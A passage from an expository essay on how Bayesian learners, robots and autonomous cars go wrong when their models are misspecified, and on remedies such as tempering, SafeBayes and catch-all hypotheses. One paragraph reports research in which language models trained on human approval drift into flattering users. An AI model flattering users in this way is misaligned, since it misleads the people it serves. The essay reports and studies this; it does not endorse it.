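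Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression, because a better probability score corresponds to a shorter code for the data. By about the 90th data point, the mixture's lead over the best single model had a probability of less than e⁻³⁰, or about one in ten trillion, under the Bayesian's own prior and model.

The experiment's designers admit that they picked an "evilly chosen" case. The effect shrinks when the easy points have a little noise of their own, and one common choice of prior avoided it until they increased the share of easy points. But several standard non-Bayesian ways of choosing a model, including cross-validation, also had severe problems with the same data. A robot that spends half its time standing still might well collect a similar mixture of perfect and noisy readings. The experiment shows that a small error in a noise model can be enough to cause the problem, but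 it does not show how often that happens in practice. The proposed repair, SafeBayes, gives the data less weight in each update.

### When the closest model is good enough, and when it isn't

Even when every model is wrong, the closest one is often usable. Grünwald and van Ommen show that in linear regression, the parameter setting with the smallest KL divergence also has the smallest average squared error and gives the correct size of that error. That setting is good enough for anyone who cares only about squared error, provided the posterior reaches it in time. Hypothesis A is likewise good enough for the robot in the room with two doors if the robot only has to guess the direction of the next step, because A favours left and left is the better guess.

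KL divergence measures how well a model predicts all observations, weighted by how often they occur, but a decision may depend on only a few of them. Grünwald and van Ommen therefore distinguish tasks for which the KL-closest model is suitable from those for which it is not. In the wall example, 2.58 metres is the single estimate that best predicts the sensor's readings in squared error, but it is dangerous to use when deciding when to brake.

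The better predictor can also lead the robot to choose the worse action. Suppose the robot wants to pass on the person's right. Waiting has a penalty of 1. If the robot passes and the person steps right, they bump into each other, which has a penalty of 4.

| | Chance of a right step | Expected cost of passing | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 0.2 | 0.8 | Pass |
| Hypothesis B | 0.8 | 3.2 | Wait |
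| Truth | 0.4 | 1.6 | Wait |

Hypothesis B's divergence from the truth is more than three times A's, but only B leads to the right action. This holds for any bump that is between 2.5 and 5 times as bad as waiting.

Here more evidence makes the robot's behaviour worse. At even odds, it expects a right step half the time and correctly waits. Once the left steps outnumber the right steps by two, its belief in A reaches 0.94 and its estimate of the cost of passing falls just below 1. From then on it passes, at a real cost of 1.6 each time, and further left steps make passing look even better to it.

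Rare dangers are a harder problem because they contribute so little to the divergence. Suppose that on one step in 1,000, whichever way the person is going, they stumble into the robot's path. One model has the correct frequency of left steps, 0.6, but puts the chance of a stumble at 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000. This error adds only 0.0036 per step to its divergence. A second model has the correct chance of a stumble but puts the frequency of left steps at 0.55, which adds 0.0051. If these are the only two models available, Bayesian updating will in the long run put nearly all the probability on the first, which underestimates the chance of a stumble by a factor of 100, even though the robot keeps seeing a stumble about every thousand steps.

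## What does a system believe instead when the true cause is missing?

A truck controller that assumes a flat road can wrongly attribute the pull of an uphill slope to a heavier load. This is misattribution, in which the effect of a cause missing from the model appears as an error in something the model does contain. The resulting false belief can look entirely reasonable.

### Credit to the wrong cause

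Suppose a car's model includes the friction between tyres and road, μ, but not the slope of the road. The car estimates μ from how quickly it slows when it brakes as hard as the tyres allow. On a flat road that deceleration is μg, where g is 9.81 m/s². On a slope at angle α, gravity adds to the braking uphill and reduces it downhill, so the deceleration is g(μ cos α + sin α) uphill and g(μ cos α − sin α) downhill.

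Suppose the true friction coefficient is 0.5 and the car learns only on a long 10 percent climb. It slows at 5.86 m/s² every time it brakes. A model that assumes a flat road can match that deceleration only with a friction coefficient of 5.86/9.81, or about 0.6. The car then uses this value to predict its stopping distance from 20 m/s (45 mph).

| Road | Predicted stopping distance | Actual stopping distance |
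|---|---|---|
| 10 percent climb | 34 m | 34 m |
| Flat | 34 m | 41 m |
| 10 percent descent | 34 m | 51 m |

Just past the crest, the car detects an obstacle and starts to brake 34 metres away from it. It hits the obstacle at about 11.5 m/s (26 mph).

More practice on the climb would only have made the car more certain of 0.6. A separate check of fit could have revealed the problem in the room with two doors, where the person's steps fitted both hypotheses badly, but it would not have helped here. The wrong model predicts every stop on the climb as well as the right one does, and its KL divergence from the process that generated those readings is zero. The model becomes misspecified only when the data include a different slope.

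A car trained equally on climbs and descents would have done better. Its estimate would average out at almost exactly 0.5, and the effect of the slope would appear as unexplained scatter in the measurements. But it would still predict 41 metres everywhere, 10 metres too short for the descent.

Linear regression has a formula for this. If an outcome is really bx + cz plus noise, and the model leaves out z, then with enough data the fitted weight on x settles at

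b + c × cov(x, z) / var(x)

where cov(x, z) measures how far x and z vary together. The second term is the credit that x receives for the work of z. It disappears when the two are unrelated, which is why the model in Ray and colleagues' simulation found the right weights despite omitting its most important input.

More data of the same kind do not change that second term. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, give the example of students who spend the least time on problem sets and get the highest grades. A model that omits aptitude would attribute the high grades to the short hours. Separating the two causes, they write, requires either expert knowledge of which causes are plausible or a different kind of data, such as the results of an intervention. The car could intervene by releasing its brakes on the climb. Gravity alone would then slow it by about 1 m/s every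 second, which a flat-road model does not predict. But the car could use that result properly only if its model included a variable for slope.

### Goals that people don't have

Robots that work around people often infer what those people want from their actions. Engineers usually describe a person's wants with a reward function, which gives each outcome a number, and assume that the person is noisily rational. This means the probability of an action is proportional to e^(β × value), where the value counts all future rewards and β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. Anything else that shapes the person's behaviour is missing from the model, and the robot will tend to mistake its effects for a preference.

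One cause that a system's model can miss is a person's short-sightedness. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated a person on a small grid with one reward nearby and another farther away. The person plans at most four steps ahead, so they don't take the far reward into account and walk to the near one. The robot assumes the person is a noisily rational planner, who would take that path only if the near reward were not much smaller than the far one. It therefore concludes that the near reward is not much smaller.

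Chan and colleagues then measured how much a wrong model of the person harms the robot's inference, using simulated people with a range of biases in 20 randomly generated decision problems and a simulated driving task. They scored the robot by the probability it finally assigned to the person's true reward. A robot that assumed a biased person was noisily rational could score worse than one that ignored the person's behaviour and kept its prior. The study used simulated people because this score requires knowing the true reward, which nobody can look up for a real person.

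In the same experiments, a robot given the kind of bias but not its strength often did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. Even assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness helped, for example a gradual discount on later rewards when the person had a fixed planning horizon.

In the driving task, short-sighted planning, a bias, made drivers' rewards easier to infer. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four rewards, so watching them removed only 0.3 percent of the robot's uncertainty. When drivers planned only three steps ahead, those who cared enough about speed left the road to overtake, and a robot that correctly modeled their planning removed about half of its uncertainty. The harm in the other experiments therefore came more from the mismatch between person and model than from the bias itself.

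### Options that people never had

A robot can also be wrong about which options a person had. Suppose someone walks along a muddy path beside a pavement. The path is worth 1 to a person who likes mud and −1 to a person who dislikes it, and the pavement is worth 0 to both. Under the noisily rational model with β equal to 1, a person who likes mud has a 73 percent chance of taking the path, and a person who dislikes it has a 27 percent chance. Each walk therefore multiplies the robot's odds that the person likes mud by 2.7, and five walks raise them from even to 148 to 1. But if a fence that the robot can't see blocks the pavement, everybody takes the path, and the five walks are no evidence that the person likes mud.

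*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* shows that this kind of error is worst when the best option the person actually has is the worst one the robot thinks they have. In its simulations, people demonstrated routes across grids containing lava. In one case, the person has only two routes, both long and through lava, and picks the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list of possible routes includes that one and several that are shorter and have less lava, but omits the route the person rejected. The robot therefore infers that the person prefers long routes with as much lava as possible.

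The paper measured the effect of these errors as regret, the reward lost compared with a robot that had the right list. When the robot's list included the best route, which the person couldn't take, but left out some options the person did have, average regret was 2.06 and the worst case was 24.7. When the list included that kind of route but left out none of the person's options, average regret was 0.23. A complete list includes whatever the person rejected, so their choice can't rank last on it unless they had no alternative, as with the fenced-off pavement. The paper therefore suggests that designers should err towards assuming too many options. However, median regret was zero for every kind of error, so most mistakes about the options did not change what the robot did.

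The robot also tended to be too certain when its list was too short and not certain enough when it was too long. In another experiment, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot assumed that they had also considered and rejected one that avoided the lava without reaching the goal. This left the robot less certain than correct inference would have, but its belief still led to a worse route.

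### How accurate does a model of a person have to be?

Every model of human behaviour is wrong to some extent, so designers need to know how quickly the inferred reward gets worse as the model does. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied robots that pick the reward under which the observed actions are most probable. They measured the model's error by the KL divergence between the person's real and predicted behaviour, and the resulting error in the reward by the distance between the inferred and true reward parameters.

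Their first theorem applies to any task with continuous actions, any model and any set of recorded actions. It shows that, however small the allowed divergence between the model and the person, there is a possible person for whom each recorded action is the most likely one and whose reward the robot gets badly wrong. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. This person likes low numbers but is also fixated on a tiny interval around 1. The robot sees them pick 1 and infers that they like high numbers. The fixation adds little to the divergence because the interval is so narrow that the person seldom picks from it.

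The same construction works for any true reward, so the robot's estimate can be wrong by at least half the width of the range of possible rewards. Hong and colleagues state a stronger bound, half the largest possible squared distance, but their proof doesn't support it when the estimate falls in the middle of the range. They consider this case unlikely in practice because the fixation has to be on exactly the actions that happen to be in the data.

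The second theorem rules out such people by adding two conditions. First, a single reward must explain the behaviour best. Second, the log-probability of every action, plotted against the reward parameters, must curve downwards by at least some amount c everywhere. Then, on average over data sets,

(error in the reward)² ≤ (2/c) × KL(person, model)

When data are plentiful, a reward at distance d from the best-fitting one predicts the person's actions worse by at least cd²/2 per action, because of the curvature. The true reward predicts them worse than the best-fitting one by at most the KL divergence, because no prediction can be more accurate on average than the person's own probabilities. So if d is the distance between the true and best-fitting rewards, cd²/2 is at most the divergence. Because this bounds the squared error, reducing the guaranteed error by a factor of 10 requires reducing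 the divergence by a factor of 100.

The curvature condition roughly means that once an action has become less attractive as a reward parameter rises, it can't become attractive again. Hong and colleagues found a nine-square grid that violates this condition. In that grid, moving up from the centre is best when the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

In their experiments on three grids with lava, simulated people underestimated their chance of slipping or gave too little weight to later rewards. In the game Lunar Lander, where the robot had to infer the position of the landing pad, simulated pilots misjudged the craft's engines or were still learning to fly it. In all of these experiments, small errors in the model of the person went with small errors in the inferred reward.

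Finally, Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. A robot expecting skilled pilots could easily infer from these crashes that the landing pad was nearer the middle than it was. The robot's estimate of the pad's position improved as they shifted its model of the players step by step from a skilled pilot to the imitation program.

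This test was favourable because each step moved the model straight towards the right answer, which a designer who doesn't know that answer can't do. Hong and colleagues also note that some environments would amplify small errors in the reward, so their bound covers the reward itself and not how well a robot performs with it.

Their results are compatible with those of Chan and colleagues, because treating a short-sighted person as far-sighted can be a large modeling error, and a bound that grows with that error allows a large mistake.

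### Treating one's own action as evidence

A system that acts on a model learned from recordings of someone else can make a kind of error that a system that only observes cannot. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this error with a game in which one box holds a prize and another holds a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. The model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

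This model works perfectly as a predictor. Before the expert moves, each box has a probability of one half. Once the expert opens box 1, the prize must be there, and the model correctly predicts a prize.

Now the system plays the game itself by copying what the expert would probably do. The model gives each box a probability of one half, so the system picks one at random, say box 1. It then updates on that choice as if the expert had made it:

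P(prize in 1 | box 1 opened) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The system is now certain of a prize, although the true probability is still one half. It would have been equally certain if it had picked box 2. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

The mistake lies in the causal structure. The expert's choice depended on where the prize was, and the system's choice did not. Statisticians distinguish between conditioning on an action, which treats it as a clue to whatever caused it, and intervening, written do(a), which treats it as set from outside. Let h be the hidden fact, a the action and o the outcome that follows. The two updates are

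- conditioning: P(h | a, o) ∝ P(h) × P(a | h) × P(o | h, a)
- intervening: P(h | do(a), o) ∝ P(h) × P(o | h, a)

Treating an action as an intervention drops the factor P(a | h) from the belief update, so the system learns from the result of its action but not from the fact that it acted. Standard POMDP filters already work this way. Models that learn to predict actions and observations as one sequence risk treating their own actions as evidence.

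A game with five levers shows how strong the effect can be. The best lever pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The expert pulls the best lever with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. If the system conditions on its own pull of lever 3, the pull multiplies the odds that lever 3 is the best, compared with any other lever, by 6. A payout then multiplies those odds by 3, and a failure divides them by 3. Even a failed pull therefore doubles the odds, so the system grows more confident in whichever lever it pulls, even when the lever doesn't pay out.

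Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls for each method, and lever 1 was the best in all of them. In one run with conditioning, the system pulled lever 3 on 19 of its 20 turns and won only five times. It then calculated odds of about 31 billion to 1 that lever 3 was better than lever 1. With the same pulls and payouts, treating the pulls as interventions gives odds of about 20,000 to 1 against lever 3 being better. The system also got stuck on a bad lever in another run with conditioning, but in all three runs with intervention it was mostly pulling lever 1 by the end.

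For a car trained on recordings of human drivers, the hidden fact might be a child whom the driver could see but the camera could not. The recorded drivers brake when they see a child and carry on when the road is clear. A system that conditions on its own actions could then treat not having braked as evidence that there is no child.

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, produced self-delusion in a network trained to open a padlock with 15 switches. Ten digits of the code were always the same and five changed from game to game, but the experts in the training data knew all 15. The network therefore learned that the padlock opens once the last five switches are set, and it predicted success even when it had set them by guessing. Further training on the network's own attempts reduced the KL divergence between its predictions and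 the truth from 1.39 to 0.18, because it largely stopped predicting that its guesses would be right. Its success rate hardly changed, rising from 16.3 to 17.1 percent.

This remedy works because the network's own attempts contain no hidden knowledge, but it requires the system to fail many times, which is harmless with a padlock but not with a car. Ortega and colleagues propose instead that an expert who knows the hidden fact tell the system, after each of its actions, what the expert would have done. Old recordings can't supply this feedback, because they show only what followed from the expert's own actions. The problem is smaller when observations soon reveal the hidden fact, and it disappears if the system can see everything the expert saw.

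### When actions decide which data arrive

A system that handles its own actions correctly still influences what it learns, because its actions determine which situations it observes. The car on the climb arrived at a friction estimate of 0.6 because of the road it was on, and a planner usually chooses the road. Under a wrong model, the KL-closest hypothesis can therefore change with the system's behaviour, which depends on its beliefs.

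Economists have studied this loop in people and firms. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define an equilibrium of the loop by two conditions. The action must be the best one given the belief, and the belief must put all its probability on the hypotheses closest, in KL divergence, to the data that action generates. They prove that if behaviour settles down, it settles at such an equilibrium.

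One example is an instructor who sees a student perform, praises or criticises the student, and then sees a second performance. The two performances are independent, and the comment doesn't affect the second. But the instructor's model leaves out regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good or bad performance to be followed by a more ordinary one, so the instructor attributes any change to the comment.

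Suppose the instructor starts out honest, praising every performance above the mean and criticising every one below it. The criticised performances are on average 0.8 standard deviations below the mean, and the ones that follow are on average at the mean, so criticism seems to improve performance by 0.8. Praise seems to worsen it by 0.8 for the same reason. Now suppose dishonesty harms the instructor's reputation by, say, twice the size of the lie. Criticism seems to be worth 1.6 more than praise, so it appears worthwhile to criticise even good performances, up to 0.8 above the mean.

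But then only the best performances receive praise, and larger drops tend to follow these. Praise now seems to lower the next performance by 1.4, so the instructor praises even less. The process settles when the instructor criticises everything up to 0.88 above the mean, which is 81 percent of performances instead of half. At that point the data match the instructor's estimates of what each comment does. The instructor has tried both comments many times, so the error does not come from a lack of experiment.

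Other loops never settle. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, give an example with two actions, left and right, that each succeed half the time. The decision-maker considers only two models. In one, right succeeds 75 percent of the time and left 50 percent, and in the other the figures are reversed. Someone who favours the first model chooses right and sees it succeed half the time, as the second model predicts. As the evidence builds up, they switch to left, which also succeeds half the time, as the first model predicts, so they eventually switch back, and the cycle repeats forever. A passive observer with a wrong model usually becomes certain of something, but here the evidence keeps pulling the odds between the two models back towards even. Esponda and Pouzo point to an earlier case from Nyarko (1991), in which a monopolist with a wrong model of demand can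 never settle on one price.

At the other extreme, the chosen action may never produce any evidence against the belief. Halpern and colleagues imagine a tribe whose members perform a ritual before every dawn because they believe that the sun would not rise without it. The sun rises every day, as their model predicts. Skipping the ritual once would expose the error, but they expect that to be disastrous. Halpern and colleagues contrast this with the story of a colonial governor who paid a bounty for dead cobras, until people began to breed them. The governor's model did not include breeding and ruled out an increase in snakes, so the governor had to revise it when the number of snakes rose. Noisy data rarely contradict a model that clearly, because most models give every outcome some probability.

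A model with a missing causal link can be hard to correct, even with experiments. Suppose a car has to brake hard on 30 percent of its approaches to a blind junction if it keeps its speed, but on only 5 percent if it slows down early. Slowing carries a penalty of 1 for lost time, and hard braking carries a penalty of 10. Slowing is the better choice, with an average penalty of 1.5 against 3. But if the car's model includes only one probability of hard braking, whatever the speed, slowing appears to lose time for no benefit. The car therefore keeps its speed, and its estimate settles at 30 percent, which is correct for the way it drives. If engineers made it slow down on a random tenth of its approaches, the estimate would fall to 27.5 percent, but slowing would still appear to have no benefit.

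In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply this theory to AI systems, using a version that also covers behaviour that never settles. They call a set of actions self-justifying if every action in it is the best response to some belief that data from those actions could support. In the example with left and right, the set containing both actions is self-justifying, though neither action is on its own. A theorem from Esponda and Pouzo's later work implies that the actions a Bayesian learner keeps returning to belong to the largest self-justifying set. Xu and colleagues conclude that a system is guaranteed to be safe in the long run only if that set contains no unsafe action.

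Xu and colleagues mainly apply their theorem to language models that learn from human approval. If a model's beliefs about its users do not separate approval from accuracy, flattering them can produce feedback that makes flattery look correct. In tests on six families of language models, they found safe behaviour only within limited ranges of rewards and penalties, rather than steady improvement as penalties grew. The theorem assumes a learner that updates by Bayes' rule and ends up choosing the best action given its beliefs. Language models may not work that way, so the experiments are better evidence for the pattern than for the theorem's explanation of it. If the explanation is right, larger penalties may not be enough, and designers would have to change which hypotheses the system can hold.

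## Can a different way of updating beliefs prevent the error?

A designer who suspects that a robot's model is wrong can make the robot respond more weakly to evidence or give it more hypotheses. Weaker updates can widen intervals that are too narrow and reduce the influence of outliers. But even with weaker updates, the robot in the room with two doors still comes to believe that the person is walking to door A. An extra hypothesis can change that belief, though how quickly depends on choices the designer makes before seeing any data.

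### Giving the evidence less weight

The usual way to weaken an update is to raise the likelihood to a power w before multiplying it by the prior:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^w

With w = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with w = 0 the robot ignores the data. For values in between, each observation counts as a fraction w of an observation, and statisticians call the result a tempered posterior.

After 30 left steps and 20 right steps, Bayes' rule gave the robot odds of about a million to one for door A. With w = 0.5, each left step multiplies the odds by 2 instead of 4, so they reach only 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. Another 50 steps in the same proportions raise them to about a million to one. Even at 1,024 to 1, the robot predicts a 79.9 percent chance that the next step goes left, compared with 80 percent under Bayes' rule. The true chance is 60 percent.

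McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, prove that in a wide class of models, every w within a fixed positive range gives practically the same predictions once the sample is moderately large. This is because the posterior gathers around the same best-fitting setting for each w. They conclude that tempering alone can't repair predictions that a wrong model has made unreliable, although it can improve them in small samples.

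Tempering is more useful for correcting the width of a posterior. For a single parameter, it changes the posterior variance from 1/(nV) to 1/(wnV). This matches the sandwich formula when w = V/J, where V is the curvature and J is the slope's variability, as before. In the earlier example, where the model assumed a noise standard deviation of 1 but the real one was 3, w is 1/9. The 95 percent interval then contains the true average 95 percent of the time, instead of 49 percent. In Ray and colleagues' simulation with the omitted input, w = 1/2 would correct the intervals for both remaining weights.

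With several parameters, one w usually can't correct every interval, as Jewson points out. Suppose a model estimates two averages and assumes a noise standard deviation of 1 for both, when the real values are 3 and 1. Correcting the first interval takes w = 1/9, and correcting the second takes w = 1. Onizuka (2026), in *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence*, derives a compromise that needs no repeated simulation. Its simplest form divides the sum of the curvatures by the sum of the slope variances, which here gives 2/10, or 0.2. An earlier rule by Lyddon and colleagues gives 0.56. The first interval then contains the truth about 86 percent of the time under Onizuka's rule and 62 percent under the earlier one, but Onizuka's rule also makes the second interval more than twice as wide as it needs to be.

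None of this moves the centre of the posterior. The robot whose occasional 60-metre readings led it to place a wall at 2.58 metres instead of 2 would keep that estimate. The ideal w for that robot, V/J, is about 1/13,000. Even with this w and a flat prior, a typical interval after 1,000 readings runs from about 2.2 to 2.9 metres and misses the true distance.

### How SafeBayes picks the weight

The natural Bayesian way to choose w is to take the value that predicted the data best. Grünwald and van Ommen tried this on their regression problem, in which half the data points were exactly zero, and it did not work. It tended to pick a w close to 1, because the mixture of complicated models that caused the error also assigned the data a high probability.

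SafeBayes, their alternative, changes the score. It takes a list of candidate values, such as 1, 0.79, 0.63 and so on down to 1/256, and for each one goes through the data in order:

1. It computes the tempered posterior from the data points so far.
2. It calculates how badly each parameter setting predicts the next point, as minus the logarithm of the probability that the setting gives it.
3. It averages these losses over the posterior and adds the average to a running total.

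The method selects the candidate with the lowest total. Because it averages the losses, a mixture gets no credit for predicting better than its best member. An ordinary Bayesian score gives that credit because it averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm.

In the experiment with the zeros, SafeBayes needed about twice as many data points to reach a given error as it did when the model was correct. That is about as good as one could hope for, since half the points carried almost no information. Unlike ordinary Bayesian inference, SafeBayes was hardly affected by 50 extra inputs. When the model was correct, it was usually only slightly worse than ordinary Bayesian inference.

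A theorem from Grünwald's earlier work shows that beliefs formed with the chosen w, averaged over all time steps so far, concentrate on the KL-closest setting. The theorem requires a limit on how much the probability of an observation can differ between any two settings. Normally distributed noise violates this condition, so the theorem does not cover the regression experiments. Grünwald and van Ommen think it very likely that the condition can be dropped.

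SafeBayes picks a small w only when the ordinary posterior fails to concentrate. In the room with two doors, the posterior concentrates quickly on hypothesis A, which has the lower average loss. The total loss is therefore lowest, on average, when the robot moves to A as fast as possible, which means w = 1. SafeBayes helps a learner reach the best available model, but in this room that model causes the error.

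### Allowing for a known amount of error

A fixed w delays certainty but doesn't prevent it. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, prevent it by changing what the system conditions on. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each hypothesis if the model produced exactly the observed data. Their coarsened posterior conditions instead on the model having produced data close to those observed. A KL divergence measures closeness, and the designer specifies roughly how large it might be.

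If the expected divergence is 1/c, the answer is approximately a tempered posterior in which n observations count as

1 / (1/n + 1/c)

This number never exceeds c, however many observations there are. Miller and Dunson illustrate it with a test of whether a coin is fair, in which recording errors might shift the proportion of heads by about 0.02. That tolerance gives c = 1,250. Suppose 51 percent of 100,000 tosses are recorded as heads. If the prior odds are even, Bayes' rule gives a probability of about one in two million that the coin is fair, while the coarsened posterior gives about 96 percent. If 56 percent are recorded as heads, well outside the tolerance, the coarsened probability falls to 0.4 percent.

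For the two doors, setting the tolerance to A's actual divergence of 0.105 per step gives a c of about 9.6. The odds for A then never rise above roughly 14 to 1. That is much better than a million to 1, but the designer would have to know in advance roughly how wrong the model is. Miller and Dunson acknowledge that a system whose model is better than expected will stay less certain than it should.

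Freak readings call for a different remedy, which is to replace the log-loss with a loss that limits how much any one reading can add. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Lee, Liu and Nicholls, 2025) uses a family of losses with an adjustable exponent. One setting gives the ordinary log-loss, and another gives a limited loss equal to minus the model's probability density at the reading, plus a term that is constant for the wall robot. If the wall is 2 metres away, an ordinary reading adds about half a unit to the variable part of the log-loss, while a reading of 60 metres adds about 670,000. Under the limited loss, the 60-metre reading has practically no influence and the estimate returns to 2 metres.

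That works because the freak readings carry no information about the wall. But a robot that discounts readings that are nearly impossible under its model would also discount the first readings from a real obstacle that the model leaves out. The limited loss also helps little in the two-door case, where no single step is surprising, and still gives odds of about 400 to 1 for A.

### Can the data choose the weight?

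Several recent papers study rules for choosing w automatically. Ray and colleagues show that even if w depends on the data in any way, the tempered posterior still approaches a normal distribution, provided that w shrinks more slowly than 1/n. That distribution is centered on the best-fitting parameters of the misspecified model, so the guarantee does not correct the model itself. w must shrink more slowly than 1/√n for the posterior's average to stay close enough to the usual best-fit estimate for the standard error formulas to apply. When the model omitted an input, Bayesian cross-validation, a common method, chose values of w that shrank at roughly 1/n, so the effective number of observations stopped growing.

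Another proposal is to use the smallest w that passes a check of whether data simulated from the fitted model resemble the real data. Le (2026), in *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?*, proves that this can fail completely. In linear regression with normal noise of unknown size and a standard uninformative prior, the result of the check depends on w, the number of observations and the number of inputs, but not on the data themselves, so the data cannot affect which w is chosen. In Le's simulations, the method chose the smallest candidate value, 0.1, and the resulting 90 percent prediction intervals contained 97 to 99 percent of outcomes.

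Lee and colleagues set some data aside for choosing w. They distinguish between giving high posterior probability to the best-fitting parameters and predicting new observations well, two aims that can require different values of w. Onizuka cites a 2023 comparison by Wu and Martin in which no method of choosing w dealt with severe misspecification in every case.

Tempering may help more when a system chooses its own measurements. Li and Luo (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors*, study a program that searches for the highest point of an unknown curve and can become overconfident about areas it has already searched. In one illustration, the search with w = 0.1 had found the region of the highest peak by the tenth iteration, while the searches with w = 0.5 and w = 1 had not. The weaker update left the program uncertain enough to search elsewhere. Li and Luo also give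 a rule that lowers w whenever prediction errors exceed the stated uncertainty, but their bounds on the search's losses cover only a fixed w.

### Adding "neither door explains this"

Now give the robot a third hypothesis, that neither door explains the person's steps. This catch-all must make predictions of its own before Bayes' rule can use it, so suppose that it makes left and right equally likely. Give it a prior of 1 percent and each door 49.5 percent. The probabilities of the 50 observed steps are then:

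- door A: 0.8³⁰ × 0.2²⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁷
- door B: 0.2³⁰ × 0.8²⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻²³
- neither: 0.5⁵⁰ ≈ 8.9 × 10⁻¹⁶

The steps are about 68 times more likely under the catch-all, "neither", than under door A. Multiplying the likelihoods by the priors gives 8.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ for "neither" and 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ for A, with B negligible. The posterior for "neither" is therefore 8.9/(8.9 + 6.4), or about 58 percent.

This changes the robot's earlier choice between waiting (a penalty of 1) and passing (a penalty of 4 if the person steps right). The robot now expects a right step with probability 0.58 × 0.5 + 0.42 × 0.2, or about 0.37. Passing therefore has an expected penalty of about 1.5, close to the true value of 1.6, and the robot correctly waits. With tempering at w = 0.5, it would still pass.

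The prior matters a great deal at first and less as the steps accumulate.

| Prior for "neither" | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 12% | 90% |
| 1% | 58% | 99% |
| 10% | 94% | 99.9% |

A delay can be dangerous in itself. If the left and right steps are evenly mixed, the robot with the 1 percent prior wrongly passes until about the 28th step. With a prior of 0.1 percent, it takes about 55 steps to correct itself.

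The catch-all's predictions matter just as much. A 50:50 catch-all beats door A in the long run only if fewer than 66 percent of the steps go left. If the pacing person went left 70 percent of the time, A would be the closer hypothesis, and after 50 steps the catch-all's probability would have fallen from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent. The robot would again become certain that the person was walking to door A when they were only pacing.

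A vaguer catch-all could treat every frequency of left steps, from 0 to 100 percent, as equally likely beforehand. It would eventually become the most probable hypothesis in both cases, because it can learn the true frequency. But its probability rises more slowly, because it starts out spread over many possible frequencies. After the original 50 steps, its probability is 39 percent instead of 58, and with 70 percent of steps going left, it is still about 1 percent.

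A catch-all does little harm when the original model is right. If the person really is walking to door A and takes 40 of the 50 steps to the left, the probability of the 50:50 version drops to about one in a million. Lowering the model confidence β is a graded form of the same idea, since all of a person's actions are equally likely when β is zero.

### Keeping a possibility alive

A belief can also lose a true hypothesis that it once contained. *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) studies a car approaching an obstacle, such as a parked bus, that may hide a pedestrian. The car represents its belief as a set of particles. Each particle is a complete guess about whether there is a pedestrian and, if so, where that person started and where they are now.

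The imagined pedestrians walk forward, and some of them should soon be visible. When the car sees nobody, an ordinary filter reduces the weight of those particles, and the belief in a pedestrian fades. But a real pedestrian may still be standing behind the bus. Chen and colleagues therefore add a belief reset, which keeps returning the imagined pedestrian to the starting point while the car sees nobody and the hiding place remains out of view. Once the car can see into the hiding place, the filter again treats seeing nobody as evidence that no pedestrian is there.

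In one simulated run without the reset, the belief fell to zero and the car accelerated. A pedestrian came into view after about 4.2 seconds, too late for the car to stop. With the reset, the car slowed and passed safely. Something similar might have helped the Waymo car that lost a police officer's instruction when traffic hid the officer.

The planner also uses hypothesis injection. Before it compares possible manoeuvres, it makes a temporary copy of the belief and gives a fraction of the copied particles abnormal behaviour, such as a sudden surge, a reversal or a freeze. It then tests each manoeuvre against pedestrians simulated from this copy. The real belief does not change, so the car can prepare for a surge without raising its estimate of how likely one is.

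Chen and colleagues ran 600 simulated encounters for each setting, across five kinds of difficult pedestrian. In the first four rows below, the car starts with an 80 percent belief that somebody is there.

| Particles with injected behaviour | Initial belief in a pedestrian | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 80% | 7.7% |
| 30% | 80% | 5.3% |
| 80% | 80% | 2.3% |
| 30% | 40% | 12.0% |
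| 30% | 20% | 29.3% |
| 30% | 0% | 75.0% |

The last row shows the familiar problem with a prior of zero. Injection changes how imagined pedestrians behave, so it has no effect if the belief contains no pedestrian. Extra caution also lengthened successful trips, from an average of 8.0 seconds with no injection to 9.1 seconds with the most.

With 30 percent injection and an 80 percent initial belief, the planner did much better than the alternatives in the study. A car that reacted only to visible pedestrians collided in 82 percent of runs, one that always slowed near the obstacle in 41 percent, and one trained by reinforcement learning in 28 percent. However, three of the five test behaviours, in which pedestrians suddenly accelerate, turn back or stop, closely resemble the surge, reversal and freeze that the planner models. The results therefore show that it helps to plan for surprises the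 designers thought of. They are weaker evidence about surprises nobody listed, and all the tests took place in an idealised simulation.

### Models that grow, and what they cost

Some models add hypotheses when they are needed to explain the data. In an ordinary hidden Markov model, the world moves between a fixed number of hidden states. *Scalable nonparametric Bayesian learning for heterogeneous and dynamic velocity fields* (2021) uses a version with no fixed number of states, which Beal and colleagues introduced in 2002. At each step, the model can return to a state it has used before, with a probability that depends on past visits, or add a new one. *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (2013) applies a similar idea to planning. It learns from a group of related tasks which hidden features make their dynamics differ, and its prior sets no limit on the number of features.

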